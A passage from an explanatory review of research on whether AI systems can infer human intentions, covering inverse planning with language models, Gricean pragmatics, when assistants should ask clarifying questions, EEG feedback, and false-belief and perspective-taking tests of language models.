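In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model suggest what a person might want and estimate how likely each action would be if each suggestion were true. They then applied Bayes' rule in a separate calculation. In one test, a person walked past an open Chinese restaurant until they could see that a Japanese one was closed, then went back to the Chinese restaurant. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best. With OpenAI's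 GPT-4o as the language model, the combined system gave a 48% probability that the person preferred Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave this ordering 1% when asked for the probabilities directly.

When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the combined system's figure fell to 0.3%, so the system had not simply learned that walking towards something means wanting it.

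Another scenario involved a simulated colleague who liked Thai and Indian food but usually ate something else, because she was ill or had little choice. The language model alone mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food. The combined system assigned a probability of 37% to her real preferences, compared with 5% for the language model alone, because it accounted for the fact that someone who loved Thai food might have eaten the same meals in those circumstances.

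Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave the language model a larger role. Their system, LIRAS, uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn a written description and a series of images into a small formal model of the situation. An inverse planner then infers what the person in the images believes or wants. The researchers compared the system's answers with people's average judgements in two older psychology experiments, one about a student looking for a food truck and the other about an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect packages.

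| Judgement | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS without the inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student believes | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| What the student wants | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| How much the astronaut values each package | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| How hard the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be perfect agreement. In the last column, Gemini still built the formal model but answered the questions from it without the planner, and its answers barely correlated with people's. A good description of the situation was evidently not enough for this language model to work out what somebody wanted.

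The gap between LIRAS and o3, a language model trained for reasoning, was smaller in a third set of puzzles, which involved collecting keys to reach gems. It widened again when a change to the written rules let one key open several doors. In one puzzle, people and LIRAS treated two gems as possible goals after the change, while o3 picked only one. But LIRAS works only on simple grids and needs someone to spell out rules that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building.

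Some of this work also uses a shared test, MMToM-QA, in which someone searches a simulated apartment for an object. On the questions about goals, Gelpí and colleagues report scores of 67.5% for their method with GPT-4, 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.3% on the full test, which includes video and questions about beliefs, compared with 93.0% for people.

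Zhang's group used language models to estimate how likely each action was, given a goal and a belief. Without special training, a model with 405 billion adjustable weights scored only about four percentage points higher than one with 8 billion. Training small models on similar apartments and using them to steer a large one helped considerably more. The method is therefore less general than it looks, because most assistants will face situations for which a thousand training videos are not available.

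All these comparisons used language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help. But the experiments show that a system can fail to infer a goal even when it has all the relevant facts, and that adding an explicit model of how goals lead to actions can fix much of the problem.

### Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Engineers working on self-driving cars often use "intention prediction" to mean something much narrower. A typical system takes a short video clip of a pedestrian's position, posture and movement, and estimates the probability that the pedestrian is about to step into the road. Developers can train it on recordings labelled with what each pedestrian did next. This is pattern recognition as defined earlier, and it doesn't require a list of goals or a model of planning.

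Leaning forward at the kerb and glancing up the road are good signs that someone is about to cross, but a person looking out for a bus may do both. Someone who intends to cross may also stand still until a car has gone by. If a dataset labels pedestrians only by whether they stepped out, this person and the one waiting for the bus get the same label. A network could predict every label correctly without distinguishing someone who wants to cross from someone who doesn't.

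A change in the street would reveal the difference. If roadworks blocked the usual crossing opposite a bakery, an inverse planner that had identified the bakery as the pedestrian's goal would predict a walk to the next crossing. A network that had learned only what people look like just before stepping out would have no basis for that prediction. Such a system may reach only the grade of prediction, despite its name. It could also have learned to track destinations, since they help to predict movement, but its accuracy on familiar streets would not show whether it had.

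For emergency braking, the car may only need to predict where the pedestrian will move. It has a fraction of a second to decide, and the pedestrian is in equal danger whether they are heading for a bakery or a bus. Knowing that someone wants to go to the bakery would be more useful to a driverless taxi whose passenger asked to get out "somewhere near here".

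## Working out what a person means from what they say

A passenger who asks a driverless taxi to stop "somewhere near here" probably doesn't want to get out in the middle of a junction, although the words allow it. Listeners routinely fill in details like this, and they can because speakers choose their words for a purpose. The choice of words is evidence of that purpose, just as an office worker's step to the left is evidence of where they are going.

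### The cooperative principle

In an everyday example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and is told, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't mention milk, but most people would understand at once that there is none left and that the speaker will buy some.

Grice had earlier defined meaning in terms of intentions that the audience is supposed to recognise. In 1975 he explained how hearers recognise them. He observed that people in a conversation usually share a purpose, and that each expects the other to contribute what the purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle, and listed specific maxims under it. Speakers should give as much information as the other person needs and no more. They should not say what they believe to be false or have no evidence for. They should be relevant, and they should be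 clear, brief and orderly.

The maxims are most useful when a speaker seems to break one. Taken literally, the reply about the supermarket is irrelevant to a question about milk. But the hearer has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, and so looks for a belief the speaker might hold that would make the reply relevant. The reply makes sense if the milk has run out and the speaker plans to buy more. The speaker could expect the hearer to work this out and did nothing to prevent it, so the hearer concludes that this is what the speaker meant.

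The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes what Grice called conversational implicatures roughly as things a hearer can work out from how someone said something, rather than from what they said. For example, "Could you close the door?" is phrased as a question, but people usually respond by closing the door.

An assistant has to make the same kind of inference when a user says, "I've finished with some of these files." A user who had finished with all of them would normally have said so, because that would be more informative. The assistant should therefore assume that some of the files are still in use unless the user says otherwise, which the user could do without contradiction by adding "in fact, with all of them."

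This inference also depends on what the user knows. If they have looked at only half the files, they may have said "some" because they don't know about the rest. Grice's principle doesn't determine how confident the assistant should be in its conclusion in either case.

### The rational speech acts model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned part of Grice's account into a calculation, now called the rational speech acts model. It resembles inverse planning, with words in place of steps. The listener asks which intended meaning would best explain the speaker's choice of word.

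Suppose a desktop holds two files, one with a red tag and the other with a red tag and a star. The user wants the assistant to open one of them and can say only "red" or "starred". The user says "red".

A literal listener treats every file that fits the word as equally likely. Both files fit "red", so each gets a probability of 1/2. If the user had said "starred", the file with the star would have had a probability of 1.

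A more sophisticated listener considers how the user chose the word. In the model, a speaker prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the right file:

P(word | file) ∝ exp(α × value of the word)

This is the rule that described the office worker's steps, with α in place of β. The value of a word is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would give to the intended file, minus any penalty for saying the word. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and gave every word the same penalty. The exponential and the logarithm then cancel, so the speaker's probability of choosing a word is proportional to the probability that the literal listener would give to the intended file after hearing it.

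If the user wants the file with only a red tag, "starred" would be false, so they say "red" with probability 1. If they want the starred file, a literal listener would choose correctly with probability 1/2 after hearing "red" and probability 1 after hearing "starred". Dividing each of these by their sum, 3/2, gives a 1/3 probability that the user says "red" and a 2/3 probability that they say "starred".

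The listener can now apply Bayes' rule. If the user was equally likely to want either file, the calculation is:

- Red only: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- Red and starred: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

The total is 2/3. Dividing by it gives 0.75 for the file with only a red tag and 0.25 for the starred one.

| File | Literal listener's probability on hearing "red" | Probability that the user would say "red" if they wanted this file | Probability for a listener who considers the choice of word |
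|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Red and starred | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |

"Red" describes both files equally well, but the listener favours the plain one because a user who wanted the starred one would probably have said "starred".

The inference should be stronger when the user chooses words more carefully. If α is 4, the probability that the user means the plain file rises to 0.94. If α is 0, the user picks at random between the words that are true of the file, and the probability falls to 0.67. It stays above a half because even this user would call the starred file "starred" half the time.

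Context can cancel the inference. Suppose the user has been working on the starred file all morning, so that before they speak there is a 0.75 probability that they want it. The weight is then 0.25 × 1 for the plain file and 0.75 × 1/3 for the starred one. Both equal 0.25, so the listener should consider the files equally likely.

To test the model, Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and showed them sets of three objects that varied in two respects, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a particular word. A third group did the same for a word they didn't know, which showed how likely people thought a speaker was to mention each object. The researchers used these bets as the prior.

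The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the average bets about words and at 0.99 with the average bets about objects. The second figure makes the model look better than it is, because in some sets the word fitted only one object or clearly ruled others out, which anyone could see without thinking about the speaker. When Frank and Goodman removed the predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlation was still high, at 0.87.

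The researchers measured the prior because they had no way to calculate it in advance. This is a serious gap for anyone building an assistant, because most of the difficulty in a request like "clean up my desktop" lies in knowing what matters to the user before they say anything. The model also needs a list of what else the speaker might have said, and for an ordinary sentence that list has no obvious end. A language model may have learned a good deal about both the prior and the alternatives from text, without doing this calculation explicitly.

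### Indirect replies and silence

In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) tested whether language models understand indirect replies. They prepared 50 everyday situations, using observations of real interactions and text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave each one four kinds of reply: words, silence, emojis and actions. In one situation, A asks B for help moving house at the weekend. B answers "Oh, my legs hurt" in the verbal version and says nothing in the silent version, which the text shows as three dots. In an example of a reply by action, someone told to write ten pages a day points to a broken laptop.

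Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 had to choose the best of five interpretations. They included small models with 3 to 8 billion weights, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six undergraduates answered the same questions.

On the verbal replies, 12 of the 15 models scored at least 0.88, close to the students' 0.99. One model with only 3.8 billion weights got every question right, so this part of the test was probably too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. The non-verbal replies were much harder. The models' average accuracy was 0.67 for actions, 0.51 for emojis and 0.45 for silence, where people scored 0.91. GPT-4o scored only 0.38 on silence, compared with 0.2 for guessing.

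Silence can be informative for the same reason as the word "red". Suppose A asks B a question and B doesn't answer. Someone willing to help would leave the question unanswered 5% of the time, and someone unwilling would do so 40% of the time. If B was equally likely to be willing or unwilling beforehand, the silence raises the probability that B is unwilling from 0.5 to 0.89 (0.40/0.45).

Eo and Lim examined the errors of three models and found that over half were abstract descriptions, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it," which is true but doesn't name an intention. Only about 11% to 23% of the errors misread what B meant, so the low scores don't mean that the models usually mistook a refusal for an agreement. The abstract answers were still wrong, because the instructions asked for the underlying intent, but they are a safer kind of mistake. If a user doesn't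 reply to "Shall I delete these?", an assistant that notices only the lack of a reply can wait, while one that takes silence for a yes may delete files the user wanted to keep.

The prompt also told the models to assume that both people were faithfully engaged in the conversation, which is close to stating Grice's cooperative principle. All four models that the researchers tested without this instruction did worse. An assistant in ordinary use has no such guarantee, since a silent user may be away from the screen.

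Putting worked examples in the prompt helped the larger models. o3's scores rose substantially, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights improved steadily with more examples. Models with 14 billion weights gained little, and the smallest ones did slightly worse. Asking the models to reason step by step was less reliable. It helped the large Llama model but lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 0.3, because it often chose literal descriptions.

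A few examples can hardly teach a model much about human silence. They more likely show it that the answer should give an intention rather than a description. If so, the larger models could already interpret many of the replies. This would fit the pattern of errors, but the experiment can't rule out that the examples taught the models a rule of thumb, such as that silence after a request means no. Models released since the experiment may also do better without examples.

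### When to ask

An assistant that is unsure what a user means can ask. Suppose it gives its best interpretation a probability p of being right, a wrong action would cost the user C, and a question would cost them c in time and annoyance. Acting immediately has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Asking costs c, provided that the answer settles the matter. The assistant should therefore ask when

(1 − p)C > c

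Let the loss from a mistake, C, be 10 and the loss from asking, c, be 1. If the probability that the assistant has understood correctly, p, is 0.8, acting has an expected loss of 2, so the assistant should ask. If p is 0.95, acting has an expected loss of 0.5, so it should go ahead. The two options are equal when p is 1 − c/C, which is 0.9 here. For a mistake with a loss of 1,000, such as destroying the only copy of a thesis, the assistant would have to be 99.9% sure before acting without asking.

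The rule works only as well as the assistant estimates p. An assistant that is 95% sure, but right only 80% of the time in such cases, will act when it should ask. It expects the user's average loss to be 0.5, but the actual average is 2. An assistant with too little confidence asks people questions whose answers it could have worked out.

Answers may also be unreliable, because the user may misunderstand the question or may not have decided what they want. If an answer would raise the probability of acting correctly only from p to q, the assistant should ask when (q − p)C > c. In the example with p at 0.8, it should ask only if q is above 0.9.

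When several things are unclear, the order of the clarifying questions affects how much trouble they cause. *Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of planning a trip. An assistant that asks about the destination and the activities at the same time has to suggest activities without knowing where the user is going, and may propose a diving holiday in Okinawa in December. The paper's system, also called Prism, first works out which questions depend on the answers to others. It then puts the independent questions together in one table and saves the rest for later.

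To do this, Prism draws on a collection of 429 common intentions, such as planning a trip, with notes on what has to be settled first. The researchers used a language model to propose these dependencies, and people then looked for counterexamples. Users rated the interaction 14.4% higher with Prism than with an earlier system that asked questions one after another, and they took 34.8% less time on average. Better ordering lowers c in the rule, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask more often.

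### Whether language models ask

According to *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026), language models usually answer a request immediately instead of asking what the user meant. In its example, a user tells a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the user's current account, leaving them with overdraft fees. It does what the user said, but the user wrongly assumed it knew how they normally pay.

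To study such cases, the researchers created 500 planning problems involving tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing planetary rovers. In each one, a simulated person had two to six goals, but the description given to the language model left out at least one. The model also received the plan that the person expected a robot to follow. The person had false beliefs about the starting situation, so the robot couldn't carry out the plan, but the plan contained clues to the missing goals. The model had to name all the person's goals and no others.

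When asked directly for the goals, none of the models asked a question first or objected to the missing information. However, the prompt asked for an answer in a single reply, and nobody was there to respond to a question, so this result doesn't show what the models would do in a conversation.

The researchers then told the models to ask questions. Another language model, which knew the person's real goals, played the person and answered. Some of the questions were good. In a rover problem, a model asked whether the person wanted an image of a certain objective, "given that the plan includes calibrating for it". It was evidently checking a possible goal it had inferred from the plan.

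The table gives the percentage of problems in which Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 named exactly the right goals, with and without the answers. The final request was worded the same way in both cases.

| Kind of problem | Gemma, without answers | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, without answers | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
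| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

In block-stacking problems, the share of missing goals that Gemma named doubled from 33% to 66%, but Qwen became worse at four of the five kinds of problem. Asking more questions did not always help. Mistral's model asked roughly six questions per problem, compared with two for Gemma, but its score on block stacking rose only from 3% to 7%.

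One reason is that the answers led the models to add goals. The share of Qwen's rover answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 5% before it asked questions to 34% afterwards. The simulated person was also unreliable. It sometimes claimed that the incomplete list of goals was complete, and at other times recited the goals, which left the model with nothing to infer. Sikes and Sreedharan acknowledge both problems, which prevent the experiment from measuring precisely how much a real user's answers would help.

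It does show that asking a question and using the answer are different skills. For Qwen on the rover problems, q was lower than p, so even a question that carried no penalty would have done harm. An agent that asks its user sensible questions about a desktop may still misuse the replies, for example by treating every file the user mentions as one they want to keep.

### How training can discourage questions

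If people train a language model by rating each of its replies separately, replies that ask the user a question are at a disadvantage, because the benefit of asking comes later in the conversation.

Suppose that 60% of users who ask for a tidier desktop want folders and 40% want only the finished files gone. A rater gives 10 points for the right result and 0 for the wrong one. An assistant that makes folders without asking will average 6. An assistant that asks first has not yet tidied anything, so a rater who sees only that reply might give it 3. Training on these scores will make an assistant more likely to guess. If the rater instead scored the whole conversation and took off 1 point for the interruption, the assistant that asked would score 9.

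This argument about incentives doesn't show how much of any particular model's reluctance comes from its training, but it suggests a remedy, which is to score a question by what follows from it. Liao and colleagues do this when training Prism. After each question, a language model simulates several ways the conversation might continue, and the question's reward is their average score. The researchers then train Prism further on the highest-scoring conversations and repeat the process with the improved model.

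The result is hard to score. Prism's reward combines how much each word contributes to expressing the intention with how confidently the model produced that word. If the model confidently writes "Okinawa" after the user has answered its questions, it has probably identified where the user wants to go. But a model that is confidently wrong about the destination would also score well, so the reward measures the model's confidence about the user's intention, and its accuracy only indirectly.

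A reward for a whole conversation will also teach the assistant to ask about everything if developers set the penalty for interruptions too low.

### Reading a reaction from the brain

Some researchers hope to detect that a user is dissatisfied without the user saying anything. Xin Xu and colleagues published a method for this, *Neural Value Alignment*, in August 2026. KAIST, the South Korean university where Xu works, announced it the following month as an AI that can sense "that's not what I meant". The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the electrical activity of participants' brains as the participants watched an AI system perform tasks.

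The participants' brains responded differently to two kinds of mistake by the AI system. A response called reward prediction error occurred when the system pursued the wrong goal, and one called state prediction error occurred when it pursued the right goal in an unexpected way. A neural network learned to distinguish the two responses. If someone wants a drink and a robot passes their cup to a guest, the first response would indicate that the robot should look for another goal. If the robot brings the drink by an odd route, the second would indicate that it should keep the goal and change its method.

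This distinction is useful because behaviour alone often does not reveal it. A user who stops an agent while it is sorting files may object to the sorting or only to the folder names. According to KAIST, however, the researchers demonstrated that the AI system could adapt in simulations, including some where the person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain signals were missing. They have therefore shown that the signals can be read from people and that a simulated system can benefit from them, but not that a working assistant can read and use them with a real user.

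Work with language models is at a similarly early stage. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system intended for people with speech or motor impairments. It records EEG while a user reads the model's answer, and the model refines the answer if the signals suggest dissatisfaction. On average, users reported greater satisfaction with this system than with the baseline versions.

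Reactions are harder to detect in spoken conversation. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) explains that detecting a reaction usually depends on knowing exactly when the event that caused it began. In a laboratory task, that might be the moment a cursor moves the wrong way. A spoken sentence has no such obvious moment, because the listener may start to disagree at any word. The researchers therefore matched the continuous EEG readings to individual words.

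Even a perfect reading of the reaction would leave much of the user's intention unknown. If an agent is considering four equally likely goals and learns that the one it tried was wrong, three remain. Asking "Do you want folders, or only the finished files gone?" could identify the right goal in one answer. The brain signal takes less effort from the user, but they can react only to something the agent has already done or proposed. It will therefore save the thesis only if the agent shows its plan before deleting anything.

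## What tests of reasoning about minds have found

Showing a plan before acting doesn't help a user who misunderstands what the plan would do. The user who believed that the "old drafts" folder held only spare copies would approve a plan to delete it. To save chapter four, the assistant has to notice that the user has a false belief. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give similar tests to language models.

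### The false-belief test

In the best-known version of the false-belief test, Sally puts a sandwich on a table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The test-taker must say where Sally will look when she comes back. Someone who considers only where the sandwich is will say under the couch, but Sally still believes it is on the table and will look there. If Sally had seen Anne move it, both ways of reasoning would give the same answer, so the test needs a false belief to distinguish them.

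Another version uses a misleading label. A bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. The right answer is that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate. The user with the "old drafts" folder has made the same kind of mistake.

In work that first appeared in 2023, Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 tasks of these two kinds. Each task came with versions in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions. The oldest models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, similar to six-year-old children (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*). Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

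Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the popcorn bag was transparent, so Sam could see what was in it. Models that had passed the original test still answered that Sam believed the label. Ullman concluded that their earlier success probably came from recognising familiar patterns in the text.

In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a larger set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but was weaker at recognising a faux pas. Meta's Llama 2 seemed to do better on the faux pas test, but follow-up work suggested that it simply tended to say that characters didn't know things. This tendency would produce the right answer, because someone who commits a faux pas doesn't realise that the remark is hurtful.

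The same researchers found that people also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, though according to Hu and colleagues, the models still did significantly worse than the people. The changes were harder for people than Ullman had assumed, so a wrong answer about the transparent bag is weak evidence that whoever gave it has no theory of mind.

The models in this dispute are now several generations old. The dispute's lasting effect is that researchers now routinely alter a test to see whether a model still passes.

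### Stories with fewer clues

Babarczy and colleagues altered the Strange Stories, a set of short texts that psychologists use to test more advanced reasoning about minds. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are, expecting him to lie. He truthfully says they are in the mountains. An explanation of his reply earns two points if it says that he expects his captors to disbelieve him and search elsewhere, but only one if it just says that he wants to mislead them.

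The researchers removed clues from one version of each story, such as the statement that the captors expect a lie. They added irrelevant facts, such as the prisoner's concussion, to another version. They gave all the versions to five language models, and divided 30 university students into three groups that each read one version.

Overall, GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the students'. GPT-3.5 and three small models did worse than people, and removing clues lowered the small models' scores more than the students'. Irrelevant facts significantly lowered the students' scores but not GPT-4o's.

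The students and GPT-4o both had more difficulty with stories about an unfamiliar world than with stories about people's mental states. The unfamiliar stories described invented animals, such as "floots", which climb so high that the lack of oxygen makes them drowsy. Students and model had to explain how scavengers that climb badly can eat floots without hunting them. Out of two points, the students averaged 1.52 on these stories and GPT-4o averaged 1.43. Both averaged at least 1.84 on every other kind, including the stories about mental states.

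The comparison favours GPT-4o a little. The stories about invented animals were new, but the others date from 1994 and 2009. The altered versions kept the original plots, which may have been in its training data. The students were native Hungarian speakers reading in English.

### Games against an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people using two repeated games. A story usually tells the reader what each character has seen, but in these games a player has to infer from an opponent's moves what that opponent expects.

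In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee should work when the employer is about to inspect and shirk otherwise. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect what the employee expected. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned an average of 0.533 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. The 67 human players earned 0.545, and the difference was not statistically significant.

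Older models did much worse until the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised GPT-4.1's average from 0.371 to 0.556. Some of the improvement may have come from playing less predictably rather than from thinking about the opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash increased its earnings by more than half even though its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's model also earned much more with predictions no better than chance. Without the extra instruction, DeepSeek's model had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which is easy for an employer to exploit.

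The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played against three algorithms that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. Its results improved as the algorithms became more sophisticated, while people's results got slightly worse.

The result is impressive, but GPT-5 had two advantages. Its prompt included a record of the previous ten rounds, which the human participants had to remember, and it had no time limit, while they had three seconds to choose. People might have done considerably better with the same record and no time limit. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the record would have made the comparison stronger.

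The researchers also tried to identify each player's strategy by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Of the strategies tested, the best fit for GPT-5's play in the inspection game was one in which a player anticipates how their own moves influence the opponent. However, the fitted strategy switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%, so GPT-5 may have been doing something else.

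Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured how well a model tracks its opponent's beliefs separately from how well it plays. They used a version of hide-and-seek with two places, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the opponent and the hider wins by choosing the other one. If the opponent has a 90% probability of going left, a seeker who estimates it at 55% will still go left, and so play perfectly despite a poor estimate.

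The opponents were again algorithms, so the researchers knew what each one expected the player to do. When GPT-5.4 estimated these expectations from the record of a game, its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time. It made the best choice in 66.7% of 54 decisions when using its own estimates, and in 96.3% when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual expectation.

GPT-5.4 was evidently much better at using a belief it was given than at inferring one. The experiment was small and had no human players, and the model could have found good moves by applying a simple rule to the supplied belief. This kind of result would still matter for the "old drafts" folder, because an assistant might behave sensibly if told that the user thought the files were copies, yet fail to work this out itself.

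### What another person can see

People often believe different things because they can see different things. A user who says "delete the largest file" means the largest one in the window, but an AI agent's list may include a larger hidden file. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested nine leading models that accept images on a similar situation in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026).

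Each image showed three blocks on a table, with a "director" on the far side. A partition hid one block from the director but not from the model. If the partition hides the largest block and the director says "move the largest block to the right", the director must mean the medium one. The model had to identify which blocks the director could see in one prompt, and which block to move, given the director's request, in a separate prompt.

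On average, the models correctly answered the question about what the director could see 71.3% of the time, but chose the right block only 12.0% of the time. They usually chose the block that the director couldn't see. Gemini 3.0 Pro, however, chose correctly in all 12 scenes, while the other eight models together made one correct choice in 96 attempts.

The researchers also combined the questions in one prompt, asking what the director could see and then which block to move. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 12.

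| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Poor vision doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, each of the seven models they retested chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. Adding a fourth block made little difference to the original result.

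The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which is not how people normally use them for difficult tasks. The combined prompt partly made up for this, and several models then did well. But a user who asks an agent to delete the largest file won't first ask it which files the user can see.

Adults often make the same mistake. In two earlier studies, their accuracy was about 44 percentage points lower when they had to act on a director's request than when they had to say what the director could see. For children and teenagers, the gap ranged from 59 points in the oldest group to 72 in the youngest. The models' average gap was 59 points. Most adults who chose the wrong object presumably had a theory of mind but failed to use it, and the same could be true of a model.

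The gap is a slightly misleading measure because doing badly on both questions makes it smaller. Kimi's gap was smaller than human adults' only because Kimi often gave wrong answers about what the director could see. The human studies also used somewhat different versions of the task.

### Intentions in moving triangles

People readily see intentions in very simple movements. Psychologists have studied this with silent animations of two triangles. In some clips, one triangle seems to coax, mock or trick the other. Viewers describe what happens, and a rater scores each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributes to the triangles. Typical adults average 4.3 on the clips that suggest coaxing, mocking or tricking.

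Zhang and colleagues gave this task to the same nine models, which averaged 2.31. Individual scores ranged from 1.0 for Grok 4.3 to 3.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had made no mistakes with the director, scored 2.9. Autistic adults in the study that supplied the human figures also averaged 2.9, so some people scored closer to the best models than to the typical adult.

The models received 16 numbered stills from each clip, arranged in a grid, rather than the animation itself. When the researchers reversed the order of the stills for four of the models, the scores hardly changed. Even a single still produced an average score of 1.96. The models were probably responding largely to the triangles' appearance and positions. If so, the test is weak evidence of whether they can infer an intention from movement.

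Human raters had also scored the people's descriptions, while three other language models scored the descriptions here. Their scores closely matched published human scores on 14 sample descriptions, but nobody checked them against human ratings of the new ones. The models were also asked only what happened in the clip, so one that wrote "the large triangle follows the small one" would score poorly, even if it could have given a good answer when asked what the large triangle wanted.

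### Reasoning in both directions

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o against the causal-model criterion described earlier, mainly by checking whether the mental states it inferred from actions agreed with the actions it predicted from mental states.

In the main scenario, a man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. In some prompts, GPT-4o was told which fruits he liked and what he believed was in each container, and had to predict which one he would go to. In others, it was told where he went and had to infer what he liked, what he believed, or both.

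Suppose a man thinks a box contains oranges and a basket contains apples. A model might give a 90% probability that he will walk to the basket if he likes only apples, and 10% if he likes both fruits. If these two preferences are equally likely at first and he walks to the basket, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that he likes only apples (0.9/(0.9 + 0.1)). A model that answers 50% when asked directly contradicts its own predictions. Even a model that expected people to walk towards fruit they dislike could pass a test of this consistency, provided it also inferred dislikes from their walks.

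GPT-4o's predictions looked good on their own. Of several simple models of human reasoning, they best matched the one that combined desires, beliefs and effort. But that model predicted 85% of the time that the man would open the nearby box, so a system that always answered "box" would have seemed quite accurate.

In an earlier report on the experiment, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) found no positive correlation between what GPT-4o inferred about the man and what its predictions implied. In another scenario with the same logic, someone at a festival chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. The correlation there was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

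GPT-4o did better on a more lenient measure, which checked whether it would predict the original action from each mental state it had inferred. In the film scenario, it did so between 81% and 89% of the time. This is an easy test because there were only two possible actions and many mental states could lead to each, and the researchers expected a score close to 100%. Still, "no coherence" in the earlier report's title seems too strong.

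GPT-4o also treated the two scenarios differently, although they were logically the same. Its predictions in one correlated at 0.48 with its predictions in the other. The correlation was 0.78 for inferences about beliefs but 0.18 for inferences about desires. The low figure for desires is the most worrying for an assistant, which has to recognise the same goal in files, emails and appointments.

These results describe a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which answered in a fixed format without writing out any reasoning. Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to behave similarly, but no one seems to have published a rerun on a newer one. The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which its developer may not make available. This ruled out Claude 3.5. The researchers also chose not to use people as the standard, so it is unclear how consistent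 an ordinary person would be.

### Changing someone's mind

A person who understands what causes someone's behaviour can also try to change it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses "planning theory of mind" to mean drawing on a causal understanding of another person, during an interaction, to plan how to influence what they think and do. It contrasts causal understanding with associative understanding, which only links signs of a mental state to the behaviour that usually follows.

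An assistant might try to stop a user from deleting "old drafts". If it has worked out that the user wants to finish a thesis and doesn't know chapter four is among those files, it will mention chapter four. An assistant that has only learned what tends to persuade people might instead write a friendly, confident message about the importance of backups. That message could also work, even though the assistant hadn't identified the user's mistake.

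The paper's conclusion, given in its title, is that language models persuade people without this kind of planning. A model's success in persuading someone is therefore poor evidence that it has worked out what that person knows or wants.

### Human-like answers or human-like computation

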